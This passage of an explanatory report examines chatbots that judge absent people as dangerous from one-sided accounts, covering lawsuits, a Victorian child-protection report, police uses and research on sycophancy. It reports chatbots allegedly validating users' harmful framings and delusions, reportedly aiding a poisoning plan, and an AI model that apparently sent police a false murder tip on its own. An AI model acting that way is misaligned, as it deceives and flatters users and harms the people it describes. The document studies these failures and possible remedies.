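On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6, and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. He issued this as an emergency order, without deciding whether her allegations are true. According to Reason (2026), OpenAI mentioned that an injunction might affect the user's right to free speech, but the judge apparently didn't discuss the point.

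The logs matter because Doe wrote her complaint without them. She had the reports, the man's emails and his descriptions of his conversations, but not what he typed. If he told ChatGPT the story and it gave its judgment unprompted, that would be strong evidence of sycophancy. He might instead have asked for a damning report in clinical language, which would look more like ghostwriting and call for a different remedy, though it could hurt her just as badly.

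Doe wants the court to stop OpenAI from generating and spreading "diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable individuals". A narrow ban on scored reports about named people would probably have prevented much of what she describes, and it's hard to see who would be worse off without them. A broader ban could also stop a chatbot from telling a frightened woman that strangulation and threats with a weapon are known warning signs, because her husband is identifiable too.

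### The Gates and Adams suits

A user can also act on a chatbot's answer without showing it to anyone. On November 5, 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him as their marriage broke down. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that, according to the complaint, she had used the chatbot for work and household questions before she asked it about the marriage. Gates alleges that it then became "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. According to the suit, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports, ChatGPT also fueled a delusion that he was abusive.

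The husband alleges that his wife later tried to poison him. She had presented some of her questions to the chatbot as self-protection, and it allegedly told her she was asking one of them "for exactly the right reason". If so, it accepted her description of him and judged her purpose by it. A claim to be in danger can make a harmful request look defensive, and the chatbot had no way to check hers.

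Police had charged the wife in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, but prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it has banned her and given information to law enforcement. In other pending cases, AI companies have argued that what a chatbot writes is protected speech and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes.

The public knows this marriage mainly through the husband's lawsuit, which is also a one-sided account. His wife's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No trial has tested whether the wife tried to poison her husband or whether her fears about him had any basis.

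An earlier case nearly reversed the roles in the mother's question. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) describe a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. The suit claims that over months of conversations ChatGPT told the son that his mother was a threat, when it should have challenged his delusions and directed him to real help. Adams had never used ChatGPT and, according to the suit, did not know what it was telling him. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how a false alarm could lead to violence against the person the chatbot wrongly called dangerous.

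Lawsuits come from the worst outcomes, so these three are weak evidence of how often such things happen. No figures seem to exist for how often people forward a chatbot's verdict on a relative or bring one to a custody hearing. A court case offers one protection that a family email doesn't, because the other side's lawyer can ask for the whole conversation, as Doe's lawyers did. The lawyer can then see what the asker wrote and what the chatbot said before the part that someone printed out.

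### A child-protection report that made the parents look safer

The best-documented case inside an institution comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where the error was to understate the risk. In 2023 a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offenses against other people. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes what happened in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

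The report recorded that the father had used a particular doll for sexual purposes. Later, it listed the same doll as a strength of the household, as evidence that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also called the parents' behavior "alleged misconduct" and credited them with care and support. The child-protection department told the regulator that this wording minimized the risk to the child.

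The worker said they used ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. As far as anyone knows, they hadn't asked a chatbot whether the parents were dangerous. But a court report describes risks and strengths, so a chatbot that writes the paragraphs also makes part of the judgment. Forbidding staff to ask chatbots for risk ratings would not prevent this if they can still use chatbots for drafting.

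A manager reviewed and signed the report. About a week after the department submitted it, one of its lawyers noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, sent the court a new one and told the people affected. The court had already removed the child from the parents under interim orders, and OVIC found that the faulty report didn't change any decision.

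The lawyer caught the problem partly because the report had American spelling, overcomplicated sentences and some sentences that made no sense. Today's models write much more smoothly, so a lawyer reading a similar report now might have only one clue, the contradiction about the doll.

OVIC concludes that the worker probably entered details of the case and that ChatGPT failed to understand the context. That is plausible for a model from 2023, but nobody could check, because an employer can't see what its staff type into their personal ChatGPT accounts. The worker might instead have entered a list of the parents' strengths that mentioned toys but not what the father had done with one of them. ChatGPT would then have written a reasonable paragraph from an incomplete account, as it might for a mother who leaves out her son's earlier violence. A better model would help with a failure to understand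 context, but it would help with an incomplete account only if it asked about what was missing.

The department then searched a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Neither figure shows how many used it to describe a family, because the signs were not proof of use and employees may have visited the site for other reasons.

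OVIC ordered the department to forbid child-protection staff from using such tools and to block a list of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, until November 5, 2026. The list left out AI features built into common search engines. The department accepted that it had broken privacy rules on accuracy and security. OVIC rejected the department's argument that the investigation had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive work.

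A ban makes sense where one bad paragraph could lead to a child being sent home to danger, and where managers can't see the prompts. It has a drawback if workers would have spent the time a chatbot saved them visiting families, but OVIC had no evidence that they did.

### Police files and school alerts

There are few documented cases of police officers or schools asking a general-purpose chatbot whether a particular person is dangerous. The practice may not be rare, since most employers can see no more of their staff's prompts than the Victorian department could. In most of the known cases, a chatbot wrote or supplied part of an official document.

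In a November 2025 ruling, the US federal judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an immigration agent using ChatGPT to write a report on an encounter in which agents had used force. The agent gave ChatGPT one brief sentence and several images. ChatGPT supplied the rest of the report, and a supervisor reading it couldn't have told which parts described what the agent had seen.

West Midlands Police in England made a similar mistake when assessing danger. In 2025 the force classed a football match in Birmingham as high risk, and a local safety group barred visiting fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The police intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, which never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable told members of Parliament that the reference to this match had come from Microsoft Copilot, after earlier denying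 that the force had used AI. The invented match was only one item in the police case, which concerned a crowd rather than one man. But people who read the report had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied some of its content.

An AI system can also contact the police itself. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four organizations filed against several AI companies, cites an October 2026 news report that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The lawsuit lists the tip among cases in which AI models acted without human intervention, so it seems that no worried relative prompted it.

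Schools have more experience with false alarms, because many of them use software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of danger. The software scans pupils' own writing, not someone else's account of them, and it isn't a chatbot. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such program, Gaggle, had produced about 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

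Staff thought roughly 400 of Gaggle's alerts, slightly more than a third, were worth attention. But Gaggle looks for self-harm and nudity as well as violence, and an alert could be worth attention without involving real danger. Nobody knows how many serious messages the software missed.

A one-in-three success rate may be acceptable if the next step is a quiet conversation, but much less so if it is an arrest. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over an online remark that software had flagged. Her mother said the girl was joking, and that the police strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. With so much at stake for her, the school and the police should have wanted much better evidence before acting.

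School staff who receive an alert can at least read the pupil's exact words and ask what they meant, but a counselor who hears that a chatbot has called the son dangerous has only the chatbot's paraphrase of three words his mother remembered.

### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for passing on more warnings is the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old there killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June because of conversations about gun violence, but it hadn't told the police.

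The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees knew about the account and that some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI said it had considered a referral but did not find the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm that it required at the time.

That decision depended largely on the word "imminent." The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the staff may have been right in June that she wasn't about to hurt anyone. But requiring an imminent threat excludes dangerous people who aren't about to act. Police also had relevant information. They had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them to their lawful owner. A referral might have led an officer to connect OpenAI's information with that history, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the killings.

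The user in Tumbler Ridge wrote her own messages, and OpenAI's reviewers could read all of them. The messages were direct evidence of what was on her mind, although people also write about violence in fiction or in fantasies they never act on. When a mother writes about her son, the company has only her account. This difference matters for what a company should do, because reporting the son would require someone at OpenAI to decide that his mother's account was true.

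After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and no longer required a conversation to reveal a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, as she had done by opening a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported her under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

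These are changes to one company's policy, which it can reverse. The law is less clear. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but lawyers disagree about whether a private chat with a chatbot counts as hosted content. In the United States, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doe's suit also includes a claim for failure to warn. California courts have required psychotherapists to protect a patient's identifiable victims since the 1970s, but unlike a chatbot company, a therapist has met the patient.

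Looser rules will also send the police more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a company screens 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Human reviewers can discard most of the wrong flags, but they also make mistakes, both reporting harmless people and clearing dangerous ones. In Tumbler Ridge they kept a dangerous user's conversations from the police, and Doe alleges that a reviewer gave a dangerous man his account back.

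If a company extended such a rule to people whom users describe, the filter would also flag accounts from resentful ex-partners and frightened parents. The police would receive the mother's six sentences in a report from a large technology company. That report might seem more independent than a call from her, although it would contain no more information. She can call the police herself, and an officer can then ask her questions.

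### The EU's ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The banned use sounds very close to the mother's question. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

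The ban almost certainly doesn't apply to the mother, even though hurting someone is usually a crime and "Is he going to hurt someone?" therefore asks for a prediction of crime. The Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a parent worried about a child at home is a clear example.

The ban's requirements for the company that runs the chatbot are less certain. A general-purpose chatbot isn't sold for predicting crime, but in its guidelines on the banned practices, the European Commission expects providers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. A provider might do that by prohibiting such use in its terms and training its models to refuse obvious requests for it from police. The guidelines probably don't require a chatbot to turn away worried parents.

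The answer changes if the message leaves the family. Suppose a police officer in Lyon receives it from the mother, pastes it into a chatbot and asks how likely the boy is to attack someone. The officer isn't using the chatbot for personal purposes, and most of the message describes what the boy is like, saying that he is withdrawn and watches videos about weapons. If the officer relies on that description alone, the ban could well apply. The punched door and the shouted words are events that someone could check, so the officer might argue that the assessment didn't rest solely on the boy's traits. But it is unclear whether a hole in his own family's door is "directly linked" to a crime.

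The ban therefore separates checkable events from impressions, and research on one-sided accounts suggests careful readers should do the same. It does little to protect an absent person whose accuser doesn't use official channels. If Doe's ex-boyfriend had lived in Paris, he could have asked for a report on her integrity without breaking this rule, because he was a private user and her alleged lies and manipulation weren't crimes.

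### What the absent person can do

Someone whom a chatbot has wrongly called dangerous can try suing for defamation. The law varies by country, but in the United States the person generally has to show that the speaker made a false statement of fact to someone else and was at least careless in doing so, and usually that the statement caused harm.

The first difficulty is whether the judgment is a statement of fact. "He has attacked two people" is either true or false, but "He is dangerous" is closer to an opinion or a forecast. If he stays peaceful, that doesn't prove it wrong, just as a dry day doesn't prove that a 30% chance of rain was wrong. A label might still count as a statement of fact if it implies facts that don't exist, as a clinical score does when nobody carried out an assessment.

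In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the best-known American case of this kind. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzling money. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the claim was false, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm. A forwarded report could differ on two of these points, since Doe's colleagues may never have seen a warning and she describes panic attacks and humiliation. But her complaint relies on negligence, product liability and unfair competition, and doesn't claim defamation.

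The person who forwards the report is often easier to sue than the company. Repeating a defamatory statement is generally as unlawful as making it, so "ChatGPT wrote it" would be a poor defense for someone who sends false accusations to an ex-partner's employer. Many legal systems protect people who in good faith report a suspected danger to the police or child-protection services. Without that protection, a mother who feared a lawsuit might keep quiet about a son who really was planning violence.

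European data-protection law offers another route, because it requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The mother is exempt as long as she keeps the matter within the household, but the company processing her message isn't. In March 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under these rules on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, mixing the invented crime with correct details about his family.

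That error was easy to identify, because he had never killed anyone. The son would have more trouble. He could dispute that he made an "explicit threat" or had a "fixation", but he could hardly demand a correction of "he may become violent". At most, he could ask an organization that keeps the statement to record that it is an opinion, who gave it and on what basis. In a school or social-work file, that note would help a good deal, because it would restore most of what his father's email left out.

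Public bodies have additional legal duties. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner treats text that a chatbot generates about a person as newly collected personal information, so under Victorian law a department must take reasonable steps to ensure that it is accurate. Text without names is still personal information if someone could work out who it describes, so a teacher who asks a chatbot about "a 17-year-old in my class who punched a door" could still be handling personal information.

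The absent person can use these rights only if they find out about the judgment. Doe knew about the reports because her ex-boyfriend sent them to her and to people she knew. The son may never learn that his mother asked about him, and if she wrote only "my son", OpenAI couldn't easily find him in its records.

It would be worse to tell people automatically whenever someone described them to a chatbot, because a violent husband could then learn that his wife had asked whether he might kill her and where she could go. European law allows a company to withhold data when releasing it would harm someone else's rights, and a case like hers is a very good reason to do so. But the same secrecy protects a man who is inventing accusations against his wife, and the company can't confidently tell his conversations from hers.

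## How a chatbot could answer better

Once a chatbot's judgment has spread, the person it describes can do little about it, so the best time to prevent the harm is when the chatbot writes its reply. But the reply also has to help the mother, who may have good reason to be afraid.

### Four ways to answer the mother

Serious violence is probably rare among boys like her son, so labeling such a boy "dangerous" would usually be a false alarm. If the chatbot labeled them all "harmless", it would usually be right, but it would miss every boy who did become violent.

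The chatbot could refuse to judge and say nothing more. This would avoid accusing anyone, but it would leave the mother without advice on what to do about a gun or whom to call. She might take the refusal to mean that nothing is wrong, or ask another chatbot that will give her a label.

A chatbot could ask questions before judging the risk, and a single answer could matter more than the user's whole message. Suppose that half of the boys who become violent have already injured someone, compared with 5% of those who don't (both figures are invented). If the risk based on her message alone is 2%, learning that the boy has injured someone raises it to about 17%, and learning that he hasn't lowers it to about 1%. However, a frightened person may give up if the chatbot responds only with questions.

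A chatbot could instead help her stay safe without judging him, for example by suggesting that she lock away any gun. But unless it asks her questions, such advice is generic, and a reply with only safety advice assumes that he is violent.

Asking questions and helping with safety work best together, because only some of the advice depends on her answers. Locking up a gun makes sense even at a tiny risk, so the chatbot can advise it immediately, whether the risk is 1% or 17%. Telling the school that he is dangerous would require much more than a tiny risk, so the chatbot should ask about earlier violence before it says anything about the school.

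### A model answer

The left-hand column of this table, read from top to bottom, is one possible reply. Nobody has tested it.

| Sentence | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "If he is hurting someone, has a weapon in his hand, or says he will kill someone or himself tonight, get to safety and call the emergency number." | In an emergency she has no time to read further or answer questions. |
| "If there is a gun in the house, lock it away or get it out tonight, but not in front of him." | This is worth doing even if the risk is tiny. The warning matters because seeing her do it could start another fight. |
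| "I can't tell from your message whether he will hurt anyone." | This rules out false reassurance as well as a false accusation. |
| "What you describe would frighten most parents, and it makes sense to take it seriously." | It acknowledges her fear without describing his character. |
| "Has he ever injured anyone, tried to get a weapon, or talked about hurting himself or a particular person?" | These are events she may know about, and her answers could change the advice. |
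| "When he is calm and you feel safe, ask him what he meant, and ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide." | Only he knows what "you'll be sorry" meant, and it may have been about himself. |
| "If you are still worried after that, call a crisis line; you don't have to be sure he is dangerous." | She can get help from a person without first proving anything about her son. |

The questions leave out several facts an assessor would want, such as how long he has been withdrawn. The chatbot can ask about those in a second reply.

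### When the questions should wait

Some facts should make a chatbot refer the asker to emergency services before it does anything else:

- Someone is attacking another person, has just badly injured them, or won't let them leave.
- The person has made a threat and is carrying a weapon or has gone to get one.
- The person has said they will kill someone, or themselves, and could do it within hours.
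- The person has recently choked someone, even if the victim seems fine, because injuries to the neck can become dangerous later.
- The person has taken an overdose or seriously hurt themselves.

These are matters of judgment, not a tested cut-off. They combine ordinary medical caution with warning signs from threat assessment and the Danger Assessment. OpenAI once required a known target, method and time before it would consider a referral to the police. A chatbot shouldn't wait until it knows all three, because a man who is looking for his gun after a threat may not have said whom he means to shoot.

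A chatbot can refer someone to emergency services without predicting violence, on the grounds that waiting would do too much harm if the danger is real. Such a referral has drawbacks, since armed police may frighten a distressed teenager, and a woman may be unable to phone while her husband is listening. Other facts, such as a recent separation, controlling behavior or a gun in a house where nobody has made a threat, call for a hotline and a safety plan more than an ambulance.

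### Should the chatbot withhold a verdict?

A chatbot that has only one person's account and no way to check it shouldn't state as fact that the absent person is dangerous. It can still make conditional statements, such as "If he broke your wrist, that was domestic violence," which is correct whoever wrote the message.

The next premise is that a verdict would usually be wrong. This is true of the verdict "dangerous" when serious violence is rare, as it probably is among boys like the son. The premise is much weaker for men who have already beaten their wives, because repeat violence is common among them. If a chatbot tells the woman with the broken wrist only that it can't predict what her husband will do, she may underestimate her danger. It should add that men who have done this often do it again. Even a psychiatrist bound by the Goldwater rule could tell her that, because it is a fact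 about a group.

Some people need to hear that what is happening to them is abuse before they will act, which casts doubt on the argument's further assumption that a wrong verdict does more harm than silence. Prama and colleagues chose posts from a relationship forum partly because the writers described abuse they might not yet have recognized. A woman whose husband times her trips to the grocery store may think he is just a worrier. Telling her that this is controlling behavior could be the most useful part of the chatbot's reply, and it doesn't require predicting whether he will attack her.

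Naming the behavior still carries some risk for the husband. If his wife's account is false, she can forward a screenshot that leaves out the chatbot's "if", and a relative will read it as a finding about him. The risk seems worth taking, because a woman who is being controlled loses a lot if the chatbot won't say so. The case for words like "narcissist" or "abuser" is much weaker, because they judge his whole character without suggesting anything more she can do.

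The last premise is that the asker can get the help she needs without a verdict. A model trained to stay neutral gives some reason to doubt this. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to prefer replies that neither approved nor disapproved of what the user had done. It took an explicit position in only 0.6% of its replies to statements about harmful acts. It still validated users' feelings and accepted their descriptions of events. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that their feelings were valid and didn't discuss the cheating.

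A chatbot could fail the mother in the same way. If it avoids calling her son dangerous but spends the whole reply on how to live with a violent teenager, she will reasonably conclude that it thinks he is violent. It needs to say that it can't tell whether he is. With that condition, the argument seems right in her son's case. In the case of the woman with the broken wrist, the argument supports only the conclusion that the chatbot shouldn't claim to know what her husband will do next or what kind of person he is.

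### Sympathy without help, and help that isn't safe

A reply can also avoid a verdict by offering only comfort. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this "goal displacement". They wrote 230 requests for advice, collected 4,134 replies from 18 models, and scored them with a deletion test, in which a rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest still helps. In one invented request, a user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. The rater would remove "Take time to process this" as support but keep "file for unemployment today".

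The test included 130 requests in which a good answer had to deal with an awkward fact, such as a missed deadline. In half of these, the user was also distressed. Failure rates on these requests ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. Across all models, the failure rate was 14.1% for relationships and 11.9% for parenting, compared with 2.8% for legal questions. Of the seven leading models, six failed at most 0.8% of the time, while GPT-4o failed 17% of the time.

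So a recent leading chatbot would probably give the mother something practical, though a small or old one might not. Ariel and Laban wrote the requests and scored the replies themselves, but outside raters who scored a sample largely agreed with them. Ariel and Laban count naming a risk or directing someone to appropriate help as real help, but they don't check whether the advice is correct.

Making a model less sycophantic may not make it more practical. In a separate test, two people rated 80 replies and found 28 sycophantic replies and six that displaced the user's goal, but only three that did both. Training on preferences also seems to affect the two problems differently. In one open model, OLMo-2 7B, it cut goal displacement from 52.3% to 13.8% on requests from distressed users who faced a practical obstacle. Parikh found that the same stage of training made a newer OLMo model agree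 more with users who had stated a preference.

Practical advice can put people in danger too. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, examined answers to people whose partners had used phones, accounts or cameras to watch or harass them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked 268 answers against guidance from support organizations and other trusted sources, and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 81%.)

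The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, even though GPT-4o had been instructed to put the victim's safety first. Answers were often unsafe because of what they left out. The experts noted 88 missing warnings about alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 about changes that could make him more violent. Some advice was useless, such as using a VPN (which hides a device's internet address) against spyware already on the phone. All four chatbots also gave answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from one.

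The 86% overstates the problem, because it includes correct answers that left out one relevant step. The general-purpose models are old, and the researchers rated only single replies. Even so, the missing warnings matter for any policy of helping without judging. A chatbot that won't call a man dangerous still has to consider what he might do when he finds that his wife has changed her passwords. Some of the 114 survivors surveyed also found the answers "overwhelmingly long", which is a reason to keep the reply to the mother short.

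### Turning statements into questions

One simple remedy for sycophancy is to rephrase the user's message as a question before the model answers it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, then gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the scores rose as the user sounded surer.

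The researchers then tried several remedies on messages that weren't questions. The scores below come from their statistical model and have no natural unit. A lower score means a less sycophantic reply.

| What happens before the answer | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the message as a question | 0.16 |
| A second model rewrites the message as a question | −0.55 |

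Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the replies, including their own. The topics did not include violence.

Rewording a message as a question would do little for the mother, who already asks one, but it could do more for a man who writes "my ex is dangerous". The rewrite would also have to remove any conclusion he had stated, because in Parikh's test users who said they had settled on an option got more agreement even when they then asked a question. Naming the alternative may also help. Models agreed with 48% of neutral questions that named one option and 31% of those that named both, though they often seem to have rejected both options. "Is he dangerous, or was he just angry?" might therefore get less agreement than "Is he dangerous?"

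Rewording can also discard useful evidence. If a woman writes "I am convinced he is going to kill me" and the model receives only "Is he going to kill her?", the rewording has removed her own prediction. A better rewrite would keep her conviction, stated as a fact about her, and ask what follows from it. According to *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same research, future work could look at how reducing sycophancy affects helpfulness, empathy and users' satisfaction.

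### Giving the absent person a say

Another remedy is to make the model consider the other side. Brenner and colleagues' students made more balanced predictions after they had thought about how strong the missing arguments might be. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a similar step into training:

1. The model lists people other than the user whom the advice could affect, and keeps the three most relevant.
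2. It writes ten possible replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. A fixed copy of the model plays the user and each of the three people in turn, and accepts or vetoes each reply.
4. Training then favors the replies that everyone accepted over those that someone vetoed.

This training greatly reduced sycophancy. The trained model told 34.1% of users whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong that they were not at fault, down from 75.0%. When given each side's account of the same conflict, it told both people they were not at fault in 26.6% of pairs, down from 62.9%. Its rate of endorsing statements about harmful acts fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. The method needs no human labels and worked on four families of small models.

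However, the model also blamed more users whom the forum had cleared, and an abused woman could be one of them. The veto is especially worrying in her case because her husband would be one of the people the model plays, and a controlling man would veto any reply that told his wife how to leave. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this, but they acknowledge that a model's portrayal of what other people think may contain stereotypes. For family conflicts, it might be better to let the absent person object to claims about him but not to advice that protects the user.

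Training a chatbot to be less sycophantic could also make it a worse listener. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies so that they first showed the other person had been heard, and measures of sycophancy flagged nearly all the rewrites as validating or more positive. The same measures might flag the sentence about the mother's fear in the model answer as a fault. Sycophancy also doesn't always spoil advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a measurably sycophantic model still made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, although it suggests that conflicts involving people's identities could be different. A family argument seems closer to that kind of conflict.

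### Being clear about uncertainty

Telling a model to state its uncertainty or abstain is easy, and a two-sentence instruction changed models' behavior in *AbstentionOPSD*. But encouraging abstention can also make models less useful. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard reduced GPT-5's correct answers as well as its errors.

Hedging everything would be the bigger problem for the mother. "You may wish to consider whether securing any firearms could be appropriate" is worse than "lock the gun away", and no more honest. The chatbot should hedge its prediction about her son, because that is uncertain, but give the safety advice plainly, because there is no reason for doubt about the gun.

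### Structured tools instead of free chat

Someone who is afraid of a partner can also use an online safety tool. In the myPlan app, a woman answers a fixed set of questions, including those of the Danger Assessment, and says what matters most to her, such as her children or her privacy. The app then suggests a safety plan. I-DECIDE is a similar Australian website. Everyone answers the same questions, so such a tool can't gradually shift towards the answer the user wants.

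Randomized trials of such tools have had mixed results, though Prama and colleagues call the results promising. In an American trial with 720 women, 63% of those who used the tool from which myPlan developed had left the abusive partner a year later, compared with 53% of those who used a standard safety website. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much violence they suffered. Hegarty and colleagues tested I-DECIDE with 422 women and reported in 2019 that it did no better than a plain information site. Women who used the plain site were slightly more confident in their ability to cope.

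Women in the comparison groups improved too, so clear, static information may provide much of the benefit. A chatbot could direct a woman to such a tool, or ask its questions in the same order. But these tools are for people with abusive partners, so they wouldn't suit the mother of a 17-year-old.

### What the companies say their chatbots should do

Anthropic has the most specific guidance on one-sided accounts. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it says Claude should not give "excessively confident verdicts" when it has an incomplete or one-sided perspective. For example, Claude should not agree that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

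Anthropic used an automated classifier to check for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships, sometimes by agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations. Across all topics, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%).

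The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that contained this kind of pressure. It tested them on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude also graded the responses. Parenting was a separate category, so the 25% figure may not apply to the mother.

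OpenAI's guidance is more general. In August 2025 the company said that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the person think it through instead of giving an answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes would apply to a user who asks how to protect herself from her "violent" son when nothing she has written shows that he is violent.

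In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). On the same day, it updated GPT-6 to flatter people less, mainly for users who don't pay. Reducing flattery won't necessarily make a chatbot judge other people less often, since it can call a user's husband a narcissist without praising the user.

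In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app were mostly a list of harmful content to avoid, such as instructions for dangerous activities and harmful factual errors. Calling a user's son dangerous doesn't clearly fit any item on such a list.

A model may not follow the rules its company publishes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company has been gathering difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle. No outside group seems to have tested whether any of the three companies' chatbots follow their guidance when someone asks if a relative is dangerous. A group could do this cheaply by sending each app the mother's message and her son's version of the same argument, many times each, and counting how often the chatbot labels the other person, asks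 about earlier violence, and mentions the gun.
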